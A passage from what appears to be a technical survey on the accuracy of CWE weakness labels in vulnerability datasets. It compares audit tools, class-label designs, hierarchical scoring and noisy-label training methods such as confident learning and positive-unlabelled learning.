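The most common of these labels are CWE-20, CWE-200, CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption), CWE-284 (improper access control) and CWE-119. They are rarely wrong, but they are too broad to be good training labels. CWE-20, for instance, can describe nearly any flaw in which a program fails to check its input.

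Some of the remaining mismatches also arise because the analyst and CWEAgent choose from different sets of labels. An analyst limited to View-1003 has to label a heap overflow CWE-787, while CWEAgent can choose the more specific CWE-122. The audit counts this as an overlap rather than an exact match, although the analyst followed the NVD's rules.

Some mismatches are the tool's own mistakes. To validate it, Nong and colleagues selected 100 CVEs whose NVD label two researchers had both judged clearly correct:

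| System | Exact match | Exact or defensible | Cost per CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEAgent | 85% | 92% | $0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one prompt | 74% | 83% | $0.172 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, one prompt | 46% | 59% | $0.030 |
| TreeVul, trained on labelled code changes | 52% | 65% | – |

CWEAgent makes its predictions with GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap between 46% and 85% comes from collecting more evidence and comparing candidates one by one. But the test left out every CVE with a disputed or ambiguous label. Even on the easy cases that remained, the tool failed to match 15 of 100 correct labels, and with a sample of that size its true accuracy could be anywhere from 77% to 91%. On the full set, its error rate rose from 8% to 15.3%.

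The Arbitrator upheld the existing label in those 15.3% of cases, but Nong and colleagues exclude them from the 81% of labels they report as correct or defensible. Including them raises the share to 96%. Because of this exclusion, the fall in the 81% figure from 86–88% in 2017–2018 to 78–81% in 2023–2026 is weak evidence that labels got worse, since the tool's errors increased over the same period. The share of contradicted labels rose from 1.6% in 2017–2018 to 4.2% in 2019–2020 but was 3.8% in 2021–2026, so label quality did not decline steadily.

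The Arbitrator's flags were less reliable in the audit than in its test. In the test, 42 of its 43 flags were right (98%), compared with 434 of 564 (77%) in the audit. The difference is mostly because wrong labels were much rarer in the audit. Half of the 100 test labels were wrong, and the Arbitrator flagged one of the 50 correct ones, or 2%. In the audit it judged 7,824 mismatches, nearly all with defensible or correct labels. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 150 false flags there, close to the 130 that the reviewers found.

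The 434 confirmed errors are a minimum. In the test, the Arbitrator missed 8 of the 50 wrong labels. At that rate, the audited CVEs would contain about 520 errors, or 3.3% of the total. The true number may be higher, since the NVD had later revised all 50 of those labels, and such errors may be easier to spot. The audit also couldn't detect errors where the tool chose the same wrong label that the CVE already had.

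The estimate also depends on how strictly MITRE's root-cause rule is applied. The Arbitrator can accept a label as a defensible alternative when it describes the consequence rather than the root cause, but labels of this kind are also the most common confirmed errors. If every defensible alternative counted as wrong, the estimate would be about 9%.

### Earlier attempts to correct the labels

Incomplete labels are a larger problem than wrong ones. *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, by Şimşek, Xia and colleagues, examined more than 280,000 CVEs as of December 2024 and found that 18.4% had no weakness label, 20.8% had a placeholder and 16.2% had a discouraged or prohibited CWE.

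By then, the NVD had given a valid label to only 502 (5%) of 10,026 CVEs that had a prohibited one in August 2021. It had also changed 1,591 discouraged labels, but more than half of the replacements were invalid too.

Şimşek and colleagues built a tool, FixV2W, to suggest replacements. It uses no code or descriptions, only a network of links between CVEs, affected products and CWEs. A model called TransE represents each CVE $v$ and CWE $w$ as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{e}_v$ and $\mathbf{e}_w$, and the relation "has this weakness" as a third list, $\mathbf{r}$. It learns these numbers so that $\mathbf{e}_v + \mathbf{r}$ lies close to $\mathbf{e}_w$ for known pairs. A possible label can then get the score

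$$s(v,w) = -\lVert \mathbf{e}_v + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{e}_w \rVert,$$

where a score closer to zero means a better match. For CVE-2013-1913, which had the prohibited label CWE-189 (numeric errors), the highest-scoring candidate was CWE-190 (integer overflow). The NVD had chosen the same replacement.

FixV2W's first suggestion was right for 52% of the 502 corrected prohibited labels, and the correct CWE was among the first ten for 65%. It did much worse on discouraged labels, finding the correct replacement for 127 of 715. One reason is that it searches only within the old label's branch and View-1003, which often leaves no candidates.

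Searching within a branch makes sense for vague labels. Şimşek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the NVD's changes from one valid CWE to another stayed in the same branch. But for 80.5% of the label errors that Nong and colleagues confirmed, the correct label is in a different weakness family. The two studies group CWEs differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a method like FixV2W can make vague labels more precise but will miss most wrong labels.

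FixV2W also learns from NVD labels and treats the NVD's later corrections as the truth, so it can repeat the NVD's errors. Summers warns that language models trained on bad labels can likewise repeat them "just faster and at scale." Manual correction avoids this risk but covers fewer records. For its 2022 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE had a team review part of the NVD's data and replace labels with the most specific CWEs available.

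CWEAgent is a practical compromise because its predictions cost only 7 cents per CVE, or about $1,100 for all 15,556, plus the cost of the Arbitrator's calls. Dataset builders could use it to choose which labels to review, but they shouldn't let it replace labels automatically, because it is wrong far more often than the existing labels are.

### The NVD's 2026 change

Until April 2026, NIST aimed to analyse every CVE. It could not keep up, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 were waiting, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would prioritise vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software. It moved the older backlog to a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely re-analysing records that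 change after analysis.

For most other CVEs, the CNA's label may now be the only one, and if the CNA omits it, the record may have none. Open-source datasets will depend more on GitHub's labels in particular. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier, according to *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026).

This could make the labels more or less accurate. CNAs often know the product better than the NVD does, and they can choose from the whole catalogue. In CVE-2024-25618, CVE-2024-42477 and the zstd case from the earlier audit, the CNA had chosen a sound label and the NVD added a wrong one. But CVE-2026-28211, the `eval` flaw, kept its wrong label because the NVD never scheduled it for analysis.

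The audit shows no sudden drop in label accuracy for 2026. The evidence contradicts 3.1% of that year's labels, compared with 4.5% for 2025. However, the 2026 group includes CVEs from before the change. A better test would compare analysed and unanalysed records from the same CNA and weakness type.

The change also makes it riskier to keep only CVEs that NVD analysts have labelled, because the dataset would now favour government and critical software, and there is no evidence yet that its labels would be better. Builders can keep CVEs with and without NVD analysts' labels if they save every label with its source, date and CWE version. The version matters because a label that was right when assigned may need replacing after MITRE changes the catalogue, as it did in October 2026 when it deprecated CWE-613 (insufficient session expiration).

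## Choosing class labels and scores when categories overlap

Even if every CWE label in a dataset is defensible, someone who trains a detector to name weaknesses still has to decide which names it can choose from. The vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot have 231 different CWEs. Some of these types contain others, some cause others, and some look almost the same in code. There are five main ways to turn them into classes:

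| Design | One type contains another | One type causes another | Types share a code pattern | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most frequent CWEs | Both may remain as rival classes | Cause and effect compete | Confusion remains | Rare types |
| Merge CWEs into broader classes | Solved if both are in one class | Cause and effect often stay apart | Mostly solved | Detail |
| Predict a path down the hierarchy | Built into the path | Cause and effect may be on different branches | Confusion moves to the lower levels | Flaws with broad labels |
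| Allow several labels | Lists both | Lists both | Can list both if unsure | Simplicity, since it needs complete labels |
| Train one detector per weakness | Both detectors may respond | Both detectors may respond | Detectors flag each other's flaws | Precision on mixed code |

### Keeping only the frequent types

In VulSpot, the ten most frequent CWEs cover 75% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions that have a CWE label. Across all 21 languages they cover only 53%, so a detector limited to ten types would have no correct label for almost half of the functions.

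A shorter list of weakness types makes classification easier. In *VULREAD*, Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on R2Vul, a dataset with more than 200 types, and the network ended up predicting only one CWE. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, was 0.0004. With only 20 types from MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses, the macro-F1 rose to 0.064, which is still very low.

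Common weakness types can also overlap. *From Generalist to Specialist* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2024) merged DiverseVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul and chose the five most common CWEs: out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), CWE-119, CWE-20 and use-after-free (CWE-416). CWE-119 and CWE-20 are broad types that can also describe the out-of-bounds reads and writes.

### Merging types into broader classes

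VulSpot keeps the original labels and adds four alternatives, each based on one of MITRE's views of the catalogue. For each function, Ouchebara and Dupont start from the original CWE and move up the hierarchy to the nearest member of the view. The table shows where each view puts an integer overflow and the out-of-bounds write that it can cause:

| View | Class for CWE-190 | Class for CWE-787 | C/C++ CWEs that the view can place |
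|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1000, research concepts (top level) | CWE-682, incorrect calculation | CWE-664, improper control of a resource | 95% |
| CWE-1003, common types in the NVD | CWE-190, integer overflow | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 84% |
| CWE-699, software development | CWE-189, numeric errors | CWE-1218, memory buffer errors | 71% |
| CWE-1400, software assurance trends | CWE-1408, incorrect calculation | CWE-1399, memory safety | 95% |

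(Classes and paths in this section follow version 4 of the catalogue.)

The ten largest CWE-1400 categories cover 97% of the labelled vulnerable C and C++ functions, and 90% across all languages. Merging CWEs into these categories also removes many confusions between similar weaknesses, such as out-of-bounds reads and writes, which both count as memory safety. But use-after-free is in that category too, so a developer given only the label "memory safety" doesn't know whether to look for a missing bounds check or for memory freed too early.

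None of the four views puts the integer overflow and the resulting write in the same class. View-1003 also keeps both CWE-119 and its child, CWE-787, as classes, so one of its classes still contains another.

These percentages measure coverage, not accuracy. Ouchebara and Dupont had not published results for detectors trained on the views when they released VulSpot.

The merged classes must also suit the code. *VFCFinder* (2023), a tool that matches security advisories with their fixes, sorted 7,847 fixing commits into the OWASP Top 10, a list of web application risks. Of these, 3,133 (40%) fell into the class "Other".

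Membership relations link categories like CWE-1399 to their entries, as *SEEK* (2026) notes, so a script that follows only ChildOf links will miss those categories.

A trainer can also merge the classes after prediction. If a model gives each CWE $c$ a probability, the probability of a broader class $C$ is the sum over its members:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{c \in C} P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.35 to CWE-190 (integer overflow), 0.30 to CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) and 0.25 to CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read). Integer overflow is the most likely single weakness, but the last two are both memory-safety weaknesses, so that broader class is more likely, at 0.55 or more. Reporting the broader class alongside the individual probabilities keeps the detailed prediction available.

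### Predicting a path through the hierarchy

A hierarchical classifier chooses a broad type first and then narrows it down. Pan, Bao and colleagues described one, TreeVul, in *Fine-grained Commit-level Vulnerability Type Prediction by CWE Tree Structure* (2023). TreeVul classifies a vulnerability from the commit that fixes it, so it can't name the weakness in a function that nobody has fixed yet.

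TreeVul predicts one type at each of three levels, and each type must be a child of the one before. There are 7 choices at the first level, 28 at the second and 78 at the third. The prediction at one level is part of the input for the next. Because a wrong first choice would rule out the correct answer, TreeVul keeps several candidate paths and then picks the one with the highest combined probability.

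TreeVul improved F1 over the best earlier methods by 5.9% when classes were weighted by size and by 25.0% when they were weighted equally. The larger gain under equal weighting suggests that the hierarchy helps most with rare types, because the model can apply what it learns about their parent classes. However, in the later test by Nong and colleagues on 100 CVEs, TreeVul matched only 52% of the labels.

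The paths for the two linked weaknesses show what this design does with overlap:

- CWE-682 (incorrect calculation) → CWE-190 (integer overflow)
- CWE-664 (improper control of a resource) → CWE-118 (range error) → CWE-119 (memory access outside a buffer) → CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write)

TreeVul stops at the third level of the CWE hierarchy, so it treats CWE-787 as CWE-119. This avoids the conflict between the two labels but no longer distinguishes out-of-bounds reads from writes. An integer overflow and the out-of-bounds write it causes are in different branches from the first level, where the model must choose one.

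Depth in the CWE hierarchy is also a poor measure of how specific a label is. Pan and colleagues left out 1,734 of 8,275 commits because they considered labels at the first or second level too coarse. That rule excludes CWE-190 but keeps CWE-787, although MITRE gives both the same level of abstraction.

The hierarchy is also not a strict tree. Aghaei and colleagues point out that CWE-22 (path traversal) can be reached from two pillars. If a classifier allows only one path per weakness, the choice between the two is arbitrary.

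### Allowing several labels for one function

The most direct way to handle a chain is to list both of its weaknesses. The detector then gives each class $c$ its own probability $p_c$, and these probabilities don't have to add up to one. Training minimises the sum of the separate losses,

$$\sum_c \mathcal{L}(p_c, y_c),$$

where $y_c$ is 1 if the function has label $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a function labelled with both CWE-190 and CWE-787, the best prediction is close to 1 for each. The accuracy ceiling that comes from forcing a choice between them disappears.

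This works only if the labels are complete. If half of the functions with this flaw list only CWE-190 and the other half list only CWE-787, each missing label counts as a "no" in the loss, and both probabilities settle at 0.5. Developers can avoid this by leaving a class out of the loss for any function that nobody has checked for that class.

Combining labels from several databases is an easy way to fill the gaps, but it introduces errors. For the zstd overflow, it would add the incorrect label "race condition" to the correct "out-of-bounds write".

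There is little evidence on how well detectors perform when a vulnerability has several labels, partly because researchers often exclude such cases. VFCFinder, for example, dropped every advisory with more than one CWE. TreeVul's task is formally multi-label classification, but all the labels it predicts for a vulnerability lie on one path in the CWE tree, so it can't return both CWE-190 and CWE-787.

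### Training one detector per weakness

Al Atiiq and colleagues tested this design in 2024 with DeepSeek-Coder, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a specialist for each of their five CWEs and a general detector on all weakness types. Each test set below contains one type of weakness and an equal number of safe functions:

| Weakness | Vulnerable test functions | F1, specialist | F1, general detector |
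|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 150 | 0.887 | 0.822 |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 132 | 0.870 | 0.830 |
| CWE-119, memory access outside a buffer | 120 | 0.848 | 0.759 |
| CWE-20, improper input validation | 114 | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| CWE-416, use-after-free | 92 | 0.846 | 0.739 |

The specialists did better on every type except CWE-20, the broadest. This may be because CWE-20 covers so many kinds of mistake that its examples have little in common.

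On the full test set, which has 29,559 safe functions and every type of weakness, the general detector had a higher F1 (0.23) than the specialists (0.12 to 0.19). This comparison penalizes each specialist for missing flaws outside its own type. But the specialists also have a real problem with false alarms. Together, the five raised 25,031, compared with 7,215 for the general detector, although several of them may have flagged the same function.

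The out-of-bounds write specialist also flagged 63% of the out-of-bounds reads and 67% of the CWE-119 functions, but only 26% of the safe functions. The use-after-free specialist flagged 18% of the out-of-bounds reads, slightly more than the 15% of safe functions it flagged. This is consistent with the idea that bounds errors share a code pattern that use-after-free errors lack.

Each specialist was trained only on functions with its own weakness and on safe functions, so it had no training examples of neighbouring types to reject. The result therefore doesn't show that the types are inseparable. A fairer test would add other vulnerable functions as negative examples, leaving out any that also have the specialist's own weakness.

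Al Atiiq and colleagues also trained one model to label each function as safe or as one of the five weaknesses, and compared it with a yes-or-no detector trained on the same functions. The multi-class model had a higher F1 (0.16 against 0.12) and a lower false-alarm rate (15% against 23%), but it found slightly fewer flaws. They counted any of the five weakness labels as "vulnerable", so these scores don't measure how often the model chose the right weakness.

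Some of the difference may come from overlap itself. If a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "safe" and 0.3 each to CWE-125 and CWE-787, its top answer is "safe", even though the total probability of a flaw is 0.6. Splitting the probability between similar classes therefore makes a detector less likely to flag a function as vulnerable. A trainer can correct this by adding up the probabilities of all the weakness classes before deciding whether the function is vulnerable.

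### Guiding a model with a knowledge graph

VulReaD, which Mukhtar and colleagues presented in 2026, uses both broad and narrow classes. Its knowledge graph, a network of linked concepts, connects every CWE to at least one of 13 broad classes, such as memory management or input validation. A CWE can belong to several classes, so overlapping types need not be put in separate ones.

A large language model uses the graph to write two explanations for each function, one that fits the correct label and one that fits the opposite label. A smaller model then learns to prefer the first. For each new function, this smaller model also receives related entries from the graph, and the researchers take the predicted CWE from its explanation.

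They compared the system with and without the graph on R2Vul. They report both macro-F1 and micro-F1, which pools the predictions for all classes and so depends mostly on the frequent types:

| Version | F1, vulnerable or safe | Macro-F1, weakness type | Micro-F1, weakness type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the graph | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| With the graph | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The large gain in naming weaknesses may not be due entirely to the graph, because the version without the graph also used a different prompt, taken from an earlier system.

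Macro-F1 is also higher than micro-F1, which is odd because it means that rare types did better than common ones. One possible reason is leakage. The graph links particular CWEs to function and variable names from the large model's explanations. If some of those names came from test functions, they could reveal the correct CWE, especially for a type with few examples. Rebuilding the graph from training functions alone would show whether this happened.

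Even with the graph, a micro-F1 of 0.25 is too low for anyone to rely on the predicted type. Mukhtar and colleagues also report that the model sometimes receives many candidate CWEs and rules none of them out.

### Scoring one answer in three ways

The earlier function multiplies `count` by 32, reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. The dataset might label this function CWE-190 while the detector predicts CWE-787.

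Exact match gives this answer 0, the same as a completely unrelated weakness.

Hierarchical scoring gives partial credit for shared ancestors. *A Hierarchical Scoring System for Evaluating Automated CVE-to-CWE Assignments* proposes adding all the ancestors to both the correct and the predicted labels and then comparing the two sets. If $Y$ is the extended set of correct labels and $\hat Y$ is the extended set of predictions, then

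$$hP = \frac{|\hat Y \cap Y|}{|\hat Y|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|\hat Y \cap Y|}{|Y|}, \qquad hF = \frac{2 \cdot hP \cdot hR}{hP + hR}.$$

Here $Y$ = {190, 682} and $\hat Y$ = {787, 119, 118, 664}. The sets have nothing in common, so the answer again gets 0. (If the scorer also counts the root of the catalogue as an ancestor, every wrong answer gets some credit, and this one gets 0.25.)

The third method gives credit for defensible alternative labels, as Nong and colleagues did in their audit. This function contains both the overflow and the resulting write, so CWE-787 scores 1. If the write were in another function, a detector describing only this function should not get credit for CWE-787.

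| Answer when the label is CWE-190 | Exact match | Hierarchical F | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-682, incorrect calculation | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| CWE-369, divide by zero | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hierarchical scoring thus gives half credit for predicting a division by zero (CWE-369), which the function doesn't contain, and no credit for predicting the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) that it does contain. Counting links between entries gives the same ranking, since CWE-369 is two links from CWE-190 and CWE-787 is six. The catalogue records the causal connection in its CanPrecede links, which a tree leaves out. *CHARGE* (2026), a tool that writes security checks for hardware designs, excludes these links because they aren't strictly hierarchical.

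A scorer could follow them, but only to select answers for review, because they don't show what happened in a particular function.

Hierarchical scoring can also reward vague answers. When the label is CWE-787, the broad answer CWE-119 gets an hF of 0.86, while the neighbouring CWE-125 gets 0.75. A detector that called every bounds error CWE-119 would score well without distinguishing reads from writes. Reporting exact match alongside hF would reveal this problem.

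Defensible-alternative scoring can't be fully automatic, because someone has to look at the evidence. Nong and colleagues used a language model, the Arbitrator, which tends to accept too many answers. Their published precision implies that it accepted 46 of 100 test cases as correct, and human reviewers disagreed with 8 of those. The method can also change the measured gap between two systems. On their 100 CVEs, it narrowed CWEAgent's lead over TreeVul from 33 points to 27.

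Much of the problem disappears if the dataset lists both CWE-190 and CWE-787. A detector that answers CWE-787 then gets a hierarchical precision of 1, a recall of 4/6 and an hF of 0.80. It rightly loses recall because it found the effect but not the cause.

### Which design suits which purpose

Broad classes such as those in CWE-1400 work best for triage, the task of deciding which alerts to examine first. A security team mainly needs to know whether a warning concerns memory safety or access control, and a general detector produces fewer alerts than a set of specialized ones. The tool should show the two most likely classes, because an integer overflow labeled "incorrect calculation" may also corrupt memory. Defensible-alternative scoring suits triage because either class could lead a reviewer to the flaw.

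A repair tool needs to know the cause of a vulnerability, and a single CWE label may not identify it. *Vul-RAG* (2024) describes two use-after-free flaws (CWE-416), one caused by a race condition (CVE-2023-30772) and the other by miscounted references to an object (CVE-2023-3609). The fix depends on the cause. In examples from *VulKey* (2026), one repair for CWE-416 adds reference counting and another adds a lock. A repair dataset should therefore allow several labels per vulnerability and mark which one is the cause. Scoring should require an exact match on that label, because a fix for a division by zero does not repair an integer overflow.

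A separate detector for each weakness makes sense for a narrow search, such as when a team wants to check a codebase only for use-after-free. The team should first measure the false-alarm rate on a realistic mix of code, because balanced test sets make false alarms look much less serious.

A research benchmark should leave the choice of class labels and scores open. Its builders can keep the original CWEs and their sources, allow several labels, and add the broader classes as extra columns, as VulSpot does. Researchers can then train at any level of detail and report exact match and hF for the whole test set. To check whether mismatched predictions are defensible alternatives, a blind review of a random sample of them is enough.

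## Training on labels known to be noisy

After filtering and deduplication, a dataset still contains wrong labels, and checking every label by hand or by running the code may take too much work. Some training methods therefore start with the noisy dataset and use a model's own predictions to find suspect labels, then remove, correct or down-weight them. These methods need little more than computing time, but they rely on assumptions about how the errors arise, and vulnerability data violates several of those assumptions.

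### The noise transition matrix

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, distinguish the label $\tilde y$ that a dataset gives an example from its unknown true label $y^*$. The noise transition matrix lists how likely each given label is for each true one:

$$T_{ij} = p(\tilde y = i \mid y^* = j).$$

With two classes, it contains two error rates: the share of safe functions labelled vulnerable and the share of vulnerable functions labelled safe. The audits described earlier measured something else, the share of vulnerable *labels* that are wrong. The two can differ enormously, as in this invented dataset of 10,000 functions:

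| | Truly vulnerable | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vulnerable | 240 | 360 |
| Labelled safe | 94 | 9,306 |
| Share with the wrong label | 28% | 3.7% |

Here 60% of the vulnerable labels are wrong, although only 3.7% of the safe functions have the wrong label.

A single matrix describes label noise across the whole dataset only if the chance of an error depends on the true class and nothing else. Under that assumption, a safe function that a fixing commit re-indented would be no more likely to be mislabeled than an untouched one.

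### How confident learning works

Confident learning estimates this matrix from a model's predictions and uses the same predictions to pick out suspect labels:

1. Get out-of-sample probabilities. Split the training data into several parts (Northcutt and colleagues use four), train a model on all but one, and let it predict the part it has not seen. Repeat this for each part. A model that predicted its own training examples might simply reproduce wrong labels it had memorised.

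2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the model gives class $j$ among the $n_j$ examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x:\,\tilde y = j} \hat p(j \mid x).$$

If the model gives low probabilities to a rare class, the threshold for that class is low too.

3. Fill in the count matrix, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable of them as the likely true label. The entry $C_{ij}$ counts the examples labelled $i$ that probably belong to $j$. Leave out any example for which no class reaches its threshold.

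4. Estimate the noise. Scale each row of $C$ so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. Dividing each column by its total then gives the transition matrix.

5. Prune and retrain. The default is to remove every example whose likely true label differs from its given one. Another option removes the estimated number of errors from each class, starting with the examples whose given label has the lowest probability. The remaining examples of class $j$ get the weight $1/T_{jj}$ to compensate for those lost.

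Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The noise must depend only on an example's true class. Examples that truly belong to a class must also be more likely to receive its label than examples from any other class. The model's predicted probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as the errors do not push them across a threshold.

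### Ten functions

Suppose the packet library supplies ten functions, five with each label, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Function | Given label | Probability of "vulnerable" | Likely true label | What the code contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_name` | Vulnerable | 0.90 | Vulnerable | No bounds check |
| `read_title` | Vulnerable | 0.80 | Vulnerable | No bounds check |
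| `parse_packet` | Vulnerable | 0.40 | Not counted | No flaw of its own, but it calls `read_name` |
| `read_comment` | Vulnerable | 0.20 | Safe | A check with `>` where it needs `>=` |
| `print_stats` | Vulnerable | 0.10 | Safe | No flaw |
| `read_tag` | Safe | 0.70 | Vulnerable | No bounds check, but nobody has reported it |
| `open_log` | Safe | 0.20 | Safe | No flaw |
| `close_log` | Safe | 0.15 | Safe | No flaw |
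| `count_packets` | Safe | 0.10 | Safe | No flaw |
| `free_table` | Safe | 0.05 | Safe | No flaw |

The threshold for "vulnerable" is the average of the first five probabilities, 0.48. The threshold for "safe" is the average of 0.30, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which is 0.76. The probabilities for `parse_packet` are 0.40 for "vulnerable" and 0.60 for "safe", both below their thresholds, so its label is not flagged. A simpler rule, flagging every label that differs from the model's prediction, would have flagged it.

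| | Probably vulnerable | Probably safe | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled vulnerable | 2 | 2 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Labelled safe | 1 | 4 | 1 and 4 |

An estimated 29% of vulnerable functions (1/3.5) are labelled safe, and an estimated 38% of safe functions (2.5/6.5) are labelled vulnerable. If `parse_packet` counts as safe, the true rates are 25% and 33%, close to the estimates.

The choice of functions to remove is less successful. `print_stats` and `read_tag` do have wrong labels, but `read_comment` has a one-byte overflow, so its label is correct. The model gave it a low probability of being vulnerable because it contains a bounds check, as most safe functions of this kind do. Removing it takes away the only example that could have taught the model to tell `>` from `>=`.

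### Confident learning on vulnerability data

*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined how the builders of commonly used datasets collected their code, and how label errors affect mainstream detectors. In the worst case, F1 fell by 20.7% on average. Two denoising methods improved the detectors' performance by an average of 10.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the first describes the worst case.

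According to *When in Doubt Throw It Out* (Gong and Massacci, 2025), Nie and colleagues applied confident learning to datasets for particular CWEs, but no independent experiment has confirmed the improvement they reported. In their own, less encouraging experiment, Gong and Massacci trained a detector on 4,000 vulnerable and 4,000 safe functions from the QEMU part of Devign. Confident learning flagged 27% to 38% of these labels as likely errors, depending on the pruning rule. The detector's precision was only 63% and its recall 48%, so many of the flags may reflect the detector's mistakes rather than wrong labels.

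They also identified a smaller group of 94 "confusing" functions, for which the most probable label does not reach its threshold. One QEMU function labelled vulnerable had a 0.523 probability of being vulnerable, below the threshold of 0.682, and a 0.477 probability of being safe, just above the threshold of 0.476.

| Training data | Functions removed | Precision | Recall | Share of test functions flagged | MCC |
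|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 38% | 0.21 |
| Without suspected label errors | 2,165 | 59.1% | 76.5% | 65% | 0.25 |
| Without the 94 confusing functions | 94 | 59.3% | 77.2% | 65% | 0.25 |

(The last two columns follow from the published precision and recall on a test set with 1,000 functions of each class.)

Recall rose sharply, mostly because the detector flagged far more functions. The F1 after pruning was 0.67, the same as flagging every function in this balanced test set would give. MCC improved slightly, but removing 94 functions helped as much as removing 2,165, so the gain is weak evidence that confident learning had found real label errors. Gong and Massacci report one result per version, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

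In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such methods find the wrong labels. When they randomly changed 20% of the labels in a clean collection of Java programs, confident learning with CodeBERT found the wrong ones with an F1 of 0.96. On 60 Devign functions labelled vulnerable, taken from the 2023 audit by Croft's group, the F1 fell to 0.80. The published percentages imply that 11 of these labels were wrong. Confident learning flagged nine functions and was right about eight, while the simple disagreement rule flagged 13 and was right about nine. Eleven wrong labels are too few to show which method is better.

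### Treating safe labels as unknown

Confident learning looks for errors in both classes. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps the vulnerable labels and treats every other function as unknown, which suits datasets whose safe labels nobody has checked.

Let $s = 1$ if a function has a vulnerable label and $y = 1$ if it really is vulnerable. Suppose that every vulnerable function has the same chance $c$ of having received its label, and that no safe function has one. Then

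$$p(s=1 \mid x) = c \cdot p(y=1 \mid x), \qquad \text{so } p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}.$$

An ordinary model trained on the dataset estimates $p(s=1 \mid x)$. If vulnerable and safe code are clearly separable, its average prediction on labelled vulnerable functions kept out of training estimates $c$. If that average is 0.5, dividing by it turns a prediction of 0.3 into 0.6. This correction changes how many functions pass a cut-off but not their ranking.

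Other versions search the unknown functions for reliable negatives, those that least resemble known vulnerable code. Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, compared several of these methods on 22 releases of the Firefox browser, with 443 reported vulnerabilities and about 9,600 source files per release. Two people spent about 100 hours verifying the flaws by hand. Besides the reported ones, they found 474 that developers had repaired without a security advisory and 1,341 that were still latent, meaning that someone reported them only after a later release.

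Each detector was trained on one release and tested on the release two versions later. It used CodeBERT to represent the code and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to classify whole files. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Method | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment of noise | 0.704 | 0.578 | 0.027 |
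| Confident learning on the safe class, suspects removed | 0.717 | 0.534 | 0.030 |
| Probabilities divided by $c$ | 0.733 | 0.607 | 0.029 |
| Only reliable negatives kept as safe | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.032 |
| Reliable negatives kept, a second model relabels the rest | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.030 |
| Training with the hidden flaws labelled | 0.886 | 0.730 | 0.100 |

Only the two methods that select reliable negatives had a significantly higher AUC than the baseline. The better one closed 38% of the gap between the baseline and a detector trained with the latent flaws labeled. That gap may be overstated, because latent flaws often survived for months, so the same flawed file could appear in both the training and the test release.

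None of these methods can clean a dataset by itself. The search for reliable negatives flagged 56% of the known hidden flaws, but only 2.9% of the samples it flagged had a known flaw. Some of the others may have undiscovered flaws, so the true precision is uncertain.

*When Less is Enough* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents PILOT, a system that applies the same idea to single functions. PILOT first treats the unlabelled functions farthest from the known vulnerable ones as safe examples. It then trains CodeBERT, adds the functions that the model classifies confidently, and repeats, giving each new batch less weight. With 30% of the vulnerable labels, PILOT reached an F1 of 0.30 on BigVul, against 0.11 for the best earlier positive-unlabelled method. On Devign it reached 0.55, lower than the 0.63 for flagging every function.

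Two developers independently checked 200 of the Devign labels that differed from PILOT's, and one of the paper's authors settled their disagreements. They found 23 wrong labels, all on empty or unimplemented functions, and did not find the other 177 to be wrong. Automatically replacing all 200 labels with PILOT's would therefore have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

### Learning the easy examples first

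Self-paced learning leaves the labels alone and changes when the model sees each example. Cheng and colleagues use it in SPLVD (2025), which combines a pretrained code model with a recurrent network. Before each pass through the data, SPLVD gives every function a difficulty,

$$d_i = \begin{cases} (1 - |p_1 - p_0|)/2 & \text{if the prediction matches the label,} \\ (1 + |p_1 - p_0|)/2 & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

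where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of "vulnerable" and "safe". Because these add up to one, both lines reduce to one minus the probability of the given label. SPLVD thus uses the same signal as confident learning, but takes it from a model that may already have trained on the function.

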